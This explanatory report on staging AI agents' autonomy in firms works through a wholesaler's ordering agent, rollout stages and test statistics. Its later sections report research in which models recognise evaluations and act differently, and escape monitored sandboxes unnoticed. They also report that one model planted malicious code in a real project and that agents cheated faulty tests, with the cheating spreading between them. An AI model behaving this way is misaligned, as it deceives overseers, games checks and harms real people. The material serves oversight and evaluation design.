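AvePoint's *AI Report eBook 2026* (2026) makes the strong claim that AI adoption is "gated by readiness". EY's survey seems to support this, since organisations with connected controls reported more savings, according to EconoTimes. But successful firms have more money to spend on controls, and well-run firms may do better on both controls and savings. The same leaders also reported on both, so optimists may have rated both highly.

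The Rackspace survey suggests that governance gaps do not always prevent success. EconoTimes reports that 33% of respondents said their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case, and only 4% did not report significant gaps. Even if all of that 4% succeeded, 29% of respondents succeeded with significant gaps, which is nearly nine in ten of the successes. This may only show that "gap" is a vague word, but it still weakens the argument that firms must close their gaps before they can benefit.

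In Avanade's survey, 46% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing track of systems or permissions, according to Pogorelec. Without the same figures for slower companies, it is unclear whether speed caused the problems.

No study seems to have used a fair comparison group to test whether firms with every measure earn more from their agents. The better evidence concerns individual measures. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, for example, automatic checkers approved far fewer unauthorised actions once they had the rules. A company with 40 branches could find out more by introducing the full set of measures in 20 of them, chosen at random, and comparing their savings and incidents with those of the other 20 after six months.

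### The case against long preparation

Critics of heavy preparation argue that firms learn most from use. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested coding agents extensively before giving them to its own developers, and IMDA describes what GovTech learned afterwards. GovTech's first system for connecting the agents to outside tools required complicated set-up on each developer's computer. After the trial, it switched to the sandboxes built into the coding tools and a managed gateway where possible. It also let developers use a sandbox so that the agents would ask for approval less often. More planning might have revealed these problems, but the limited trial did reveal them. The case supports early use within limits, which GovTech had set beforehand.

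Slow approval may also push staff towards unapproved tools. In Avanade's survey, 31% of respondents reported such tools in use. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads business information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and says "blocking access doesn't work". The link to slow approval is plausible, but one manager is weak evidence, and the survey does not show whether firms with slow approval have more unapproved tools than firms with fast approval. An employer cannot log use or limit spending on an app it does not know about.

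Detailed rules can go out of date before they take effect. IMDA revised its framework within four months. NIST proposed its controls for agents in August 2025, and they were still proposals 14 months later. At METR's estimated doubling rate, the length of tasks that agents can complete grew about fifteenfold in that time. A £200 limit on refunds works with any model, so it won't go out of date as quickly as a rule that approves a particular model.

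Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), which draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders, warns that involving many people in AI investment decisions risks slowing the decisions and weakening accountability. Bain suggests putting a risk specialist in each important project team from the start, so that the risk department sees the plan before it has to approve it.

These are good arguments against giving every agent the same long review. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels. Agents with little autonomy get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those with more autonomy go to specialists for further review and testing. MSD is also building a way to enforce its rules automatically before it enables the highest levels.

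A small firm can use the cost of delay to estimate roughly how much preparation is worthwhile. Suppose the wholesaler's refund agent saves £300 of staff time each working day. Spending two weeks on the six steps above would cost £3,000 in lost savings, which is as much as the agent could lose in one bad day at its spending limit and less than it could lose without a limit. Six months of committee meetings would cost about £38,000, which is hard to justify for an agent that refunds broken jars but might be justified for one that runs the payroll.

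## How can a firm tell whether an agent is ready for wider use?

A firm can find out by giving the agent more freedom in steps and deciding in advance what evidence each step requires. This approach, called graduated autonomy, can show that ordinary mistakes are rare enough for one version of an agent, with its present tools, on the kinds of case it has already handled. It can't rule out a disaster that happens once in a million jobs, and it doesn't show how a hundred copies will behave together. The firm needs to limit the damage agents can do and run separate tests to address those risks.

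### Five stages for an ordering agent

Suppose the wholesaler wants a new agent, orders-01, to read the orders that cafés send by email and enter them in the order system. About 400 arrive each day, many of them vague ("same as last week but two more boxes of the big jars"). Clerks now spend three minutes on each order and get an item or quantity wrong in 1.5% of them. Ewan Pryce, the head of sales, owns the agent and writes down the conditions it must meet before the first test. He counts an error as serious if it would cost more than £500, such as entering 100 boxes of cheese instead of ten.

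| Stage | What the firm measures | What permits the next step | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: 600 old orders in a copy of the order system | Correct entries, choice of tools, questions about unclear orders, forbidden actions | Errors in at most 1.5% of orders; no forbidden action | Any forbidden action means a redesign and a new test |
| Beside staff: drafts for every live order for ten days, with no power to enter them | Differences between the drafts and the clerks' entries | Errors in at most 1.5%; no serious error in 4,000 orders | A serious error returns it to the sandbox |
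| With approval: a clerk agrees to each entry | Corrections, planted errors caught, time per order | Errors in at most 1.5%, including an estimate of those the clerks missed | A serious error, or clerks missing most planted errors, returns it to drafting |
| Alone on 10% of orders | Errors found when clerks check all of these orders before packing | No serious error in 1,600 orders; ordinary errors very probably below 1.5% | A serious error brings back approval for every order |
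| Wider use | Errors in a daily sample, complaints, cost of mistakes | A new decision for each increase | A serious error, or ten errors in 400 checked orders |

In the sandbox, the firm should check both the agent's result and how the agent reached it. IMDA describes tests that it ran with Google and two other Singapore agencies on agents that operate a web browser. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need. A tester who checked only whether the form was completed would have counted this as a success. From the logged reasoning, the testers could see that the agent sometimes treated the extra details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received, so they had something specific to correct.

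In the second stage, the clerks must not see the agent's drafts, because they might copy its mistakes. If 5% of drafts differ from the clerks' entries, someone else has to settle 200 cases over the ten days, and sometimes the clerk will be wrong. The comparison misses any error that the clerk and the agent both make, so that person should also check some of the matching entries. Drafting also can't show what happens after an action, such as how the agent handles a café's angry reply to a confirmation.

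Once the agent acts with approval, the clerks' corrections will understate its errors because they will miss some. If they correct 12 of 2,000 orders and catch 60% of the errors Pryce has planted, the agent probably made about 20 errors of its own, or 1%.

When the agent starts to act alone, software should choose its 10% of orders at random. If Pryce picked the easiest ones, the firm would learn little about the rest from a good result. The stage takes eight weeks at 40 orders a day, which is slow, but the clerks can check all 40 in about 80 minutes.

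Firms do not always set conditions like these. Stability Solutions, the blockchain company with 26 internal agents, has employees vet what outsiders write before its public agent receives it. According to IMDA, the company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent grows safer and more reliable, but the published account doesn't include the level of safety or reliability required. Without a defined level, the company may drop the check when employees get busy.

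### How GovTech widened access

Singapore's GovTech began rolling out coding agents in October 2025 with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. As IMDA recommends, GovTech at first limited the users, the tools and the systems. Only its own employees could use the agents, because a small group of developers in one organisation was easier to train than the whole government. The agents could use their built-in functions but not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. They also worked only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and that gave less access to data.

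In this first phase, GovTech prepared for the second by setting up central logging and monitoring, trying out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox, and having people attack these safeguards to see if they held.

The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case in mid-2026. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, and then to outside vendors and contractors. Its own developers would be the first to get connections to outside tools, starting with the design program Figma, and the rest of the government would get them later. New users would therefore mostly start with functions GovTech had already tried, while its experienced users tried the new connections. This makes it easier to tell whether the new users or the new tools caused a problem.

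IMDA's account includes no error rates and no threshold that the first phase had to meet. It is a good example of how to divide a rollout into steps, but it doesn't show whether the first phase's results justified the second.

### What 300 clean runs show

An agent can complete a test without failures and still have a fairly high failure rate. If an agent fails in a share *p* of its jobs, the chance that it completes *n* independent jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is 4.9%. So 300 jobs without a failure make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but any rate below that remains possible. In general, after *n* jobs without a failure, a firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

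If a firm's agents complete 10,000 jobs a day, 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with up to 100 failures a day. After 3,000 such runs, the upper limit is ten a day. The true figures may be much lower, but the firm has to plan for the upper limit until it has more evidence.

A test can still be useful if the agent fails a few times. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and with two it rises to about 2.1%. A firm that can tolerate a 2% failure rate could therefore accept one failure but not two.

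The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Running 30 orders ten times each produces 300 results, but if none of the 30 is in Welsh, a fault that affects only Welsh orders will stay hidden. IMDA therefore recommends varying the data as well as repeating the tests.

Retesting can mislead a firm. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of jobs. It has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 runs without a failure. If the firm rewords an instruction after each failed test without making the agent any better, the agent has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests. The firm should therefore record every attempt and use new cases after each change.

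### Harms too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that a firm would want them to happen in fewer than one job in a million. To show this by testing alone, it would need three million runs without such a failure. The wholesaler's refund agent handles 50 complaints a day, so that many runs would take 60,000 working days, or about 240 years.

The wholesaler can instead reduce what such a failure would cost. The harness holds any order from orders-01 above £1,000 until a clerk has looked at it, and the agent can send goods only to addresses in the customer file. A single bad order then costs about £1,000 at most, whatever mistake caused it. The firm can still test this limit by submitting a £5,000 order and confirming that the harness holds it. A fixed rule usually works the same way every time, so the firm learns far more about the rule from a few trials than it would about the model.

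A limit on each order helps little if every order is wrong. All copies of an agent can fail on the same morning, and the statistics above don't account for this. But such a fault is easy to find. If it affects half of all orders, a clerk who checks ten at random will miss it only about one time in a thousand. The wholesaler therefore needs a quick check early each day for sudden, widespread faults and a long record for rare, scattered ones.

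A clean test record does not justify letting an agent act alone if the firm cannot limit the damage the agent could cause. For example, an agent should not have the power to publish the whole customer list, even after 3,000 clean runs.

### When old evidence stops counting

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and cases. IMDA says a firm should consider a new review after technical changes such as a model update, changes in the business, a drop in performance, or new legal requirements.

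Two versions of a model can behave very differently. In simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A firm that had tested only one version would have badly misjudged the other, and although the newer version was much safer in this case, the next one may be worse.

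A new tool lets an agent take actions that no earlier test covered. If orders-01 gets a tool for offering discounts, its 1,600 correct orders don't show whether it will use that tool well. The firm also lacks evidence when an agent meets new kinds of cases. An agent that learned its routines on orders from British cafés has no record of handling a hotel chain that orders for 30 addresses in one spreadsheet.

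The firm does not have to start from the beginning after every change. Pryce could keep the 600 old orders as a permanent test, add every order that later goes wrong, and run the whole set overnight. That is probably enough if only the wording of a confirmation email has changed. A new model should also spend some days drafting alongside the staff. If the agent begins handling discounts, a clerk should approve them at first, while ordinary orders continue as before.

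If the supplier replaces the model every six weeks, orders-01 will never finish its eight weeks of acting alone on one version. The wholesaler could pay the supplier to keep each version available for longer, or let the new version draft orders while the old one is still working. If neither is possible, it has to rely more on limits to the damage the agent can do and accept that it will always have limited evidence.

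### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test than in real work. In an AISI test published in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

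The 96% measures how often the possibility came up, but not how it affected the model's actions. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

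One small experiment suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

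By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they compared responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A wrong description moved the results the opposite way from a correct one. So the agent's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than its awareness of being tested.

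An agent that wrongly believes everything is a test can also cause real harm. In AISI's accident in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Firms should likewise not dismiss a forbidden action in the sandbox because the agent thought the situation wasn't real.

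Because sandbox results can be wrong in either direction, the wholesaler can't correct them by adding a safety margin. It can make its tests harder to recognise by using real old emails instead of orders from "Test Café 1" for exactly £100. During the drafting stage, the harness can accept each entry and discard it without telling the model, so that the model receives the same messages as it would in live use. Pryce should then compare the error rates from each stage. If the agent made errors in 0.3% of sandbox orders but 1.2% of live ones, Pryce should use the 1.2% figure for planning.

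Live results depend on monitors, which have weaknesses of their own. AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and no ordinary customer would use it. Still, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these tests, concludes that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

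### Why one agent's record does not cover a group

An agent that passes every stage alone may still fail when it works with others. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, point out that some failures come from the way agents affect one another, so a firm could inspect each agent separately and miss them. The firm has to test the whole group. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that all the agents in a setting share, because these rules determine who can act on a failure.

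In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. Errors can cascade, as when one agent enters a wrong delivery date and the next books a van for that date. The organisation can deal with such errors alone, since it can change any of the agents, put a check between them or stop them all.

In the next stage, agents from several organisations deal with each other under agreed rules, for instance on an online marketplace. New failures come from conflicting interests and from agents whose instructions other firms cannot inspect. Suppose cafés' buying agents learn that the wholesaler's selling agent lowers its price after a third refusal, and they all start refusing three times. The wholesaler can set a minimum price for its own agent, but only the marketplace can change the rules for everyone.

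In open environments, nobody governs all the agents. A firm may not be able to verify who runs the agent it is dealing with, and large numbers of agents can produce effects that none of their owners intended. For example, thousands of shopping agents might react to the same rumour of a shortage and buy all of a wholesaler's olive oil. The wholesaler can distrust every message and cap order sizes on its own, but anything more, such as a reliable way to identify agents, requires many organisations to build shared infrastructure.

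Reid and colleagues say that a firm's decisions about where to use an agent move it from one setting to another, but the firm may not notice the change. They report that consumers' own agents are starting to use companies' services. If a café owner has such an agent write her orders, orders-01 is dealing with an agent that shares no rules with it, although Pryce may think of orders-01 as an internal tool. A clean record on orders typed by people is weak evidence of how orders-01 will handle orders written by other agents.

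### Cheating that spread between agents

The best experimental evidence that groups behave differently comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

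Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software marked each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats was not enough to stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed later agents the code that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there (34%) cheated as well.

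Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any marks. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet marked, but 82% copied one that it had already accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

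The 44% figure does not predict how many of a firm's agents will start cheating, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

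Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through the message board that OpenAI's test agents set up. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

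A firm can learn from Vaid's experiments even if it doesn't know how commonly cheating spreads between copies of an agent. It should not let copies read one another's work unless the job requires it. If they share a record, software should mark work as accepted only after a check that the agents cannot see, as Vaid suggests. The firm can also start a new session for each job. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases within the same conversation. A fresh agent that received only their notes cheated in 39% of cases, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. The firm can also plant one bad example in the shared record of a test system and count how many copies imitate it.

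### Should orders-01 take all the orders?

Orders-01 has acted alone on 10% of orders for eight weeks, and Pryce now wants it to handle all 400 a day. One copy can get through about 120 before the warehouse starts packing, so this would take four copies. Pryce added a test in which four copies work through 800 old orders together. The supplier has kept the same version of the model throughout.

| Condition | Threshold set in advance | Result |
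|---|---|---|
| Serious errors while drafting and acting alone | None in 5,600 orders | None |
| Ordinary errors while acting alone | True rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence | 14 in 1,600 (0.9%); true rate below 1.4% |
| Emergency drill | A clerk notices a fault and pauses the agent within ten minutes | Six minutes |
| Four copies together, 800 old orders | No new kind of error | Four duplicate orders |

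The duplicates occurred when a café sent a correction a few minutes after its order. One copy of the agent was still entering the order when another received the correction, found no earlier order and entered the correction as a new order. A single copy never made this mistake because it handled the emails one after another.

The argument for full expansion is that the agent makes fewer ordinary errors than the clerks, 0.9% against 1.5%, which is a difference of more than two errors a day at 400 orders. Going from 120 orders a day to 400 would also save another 14 hours of clerks' time daily, worth £224 at £16 an hour.

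But at 400 orders a day, four duplicates in 800 orders would mean about two a day. If each costs £150 in wasted deliveries and spoiled food, the firm would lose £300 a day to save £224. Returning the work to the clerks would also be hard. They could take back 120 orders with six hours of extra work, but 400 would take 20 hours, and by then Pryce would probably have moved almost three clerks to other jobs.

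The case for one copy and 120 orders is better. That saves six hours a day, or about £75 after the cost of checking 40 orders. With no serious errors in 5,600 orders, the true rate is probably below 0.054%, or at most one error every 16 working days. At that rate, the average loss would be £64 a day if every error cost £1,000, the maximum possible under the harness. The saving is therefore slightly larger than the loss even on these worst-case assumptions. However, some of the 5,600 orders were only drafted by the agent, which is not quite the same as entering them. Counting only the 1,600 orders that the agent entered alone, the worst-case loss would be £225 a day, well above the saving, so the decision depends on accepting the drafts as evidence.

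Helen Marsh, the finance director, approves 120 orders with one copy of the agent and refuses the other three copies. Tom Reilly changes the harness so that one copy receives all the emails from a given café. He will then run four copies on 3,000 old orders, which takes a few nights. If they produce no duplicates, the true duplicate rate is probably below 0.1%, or less than one every two days at full volume, and Pryce can apply again.

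They also agree on when to reduce the agent's autonomy. After a serious error, every order needs approval again until they know the cause. If any batch of 400 checked orders contains ten errors, the agent returns to its 10% share. At the current error rate of 0.9%, this would happen by chance in about one batch in 250. If the rate rose to 4%, it would happen in about 96% of batches. A batch takes two weeks at 40 checked orders a day, so a clerk also checks ten orders early each morning to catch a sudden fault. Reilly makes both reductions a setting in the harness that any clerk can change, and tests them once before the agent receives its first extra order.
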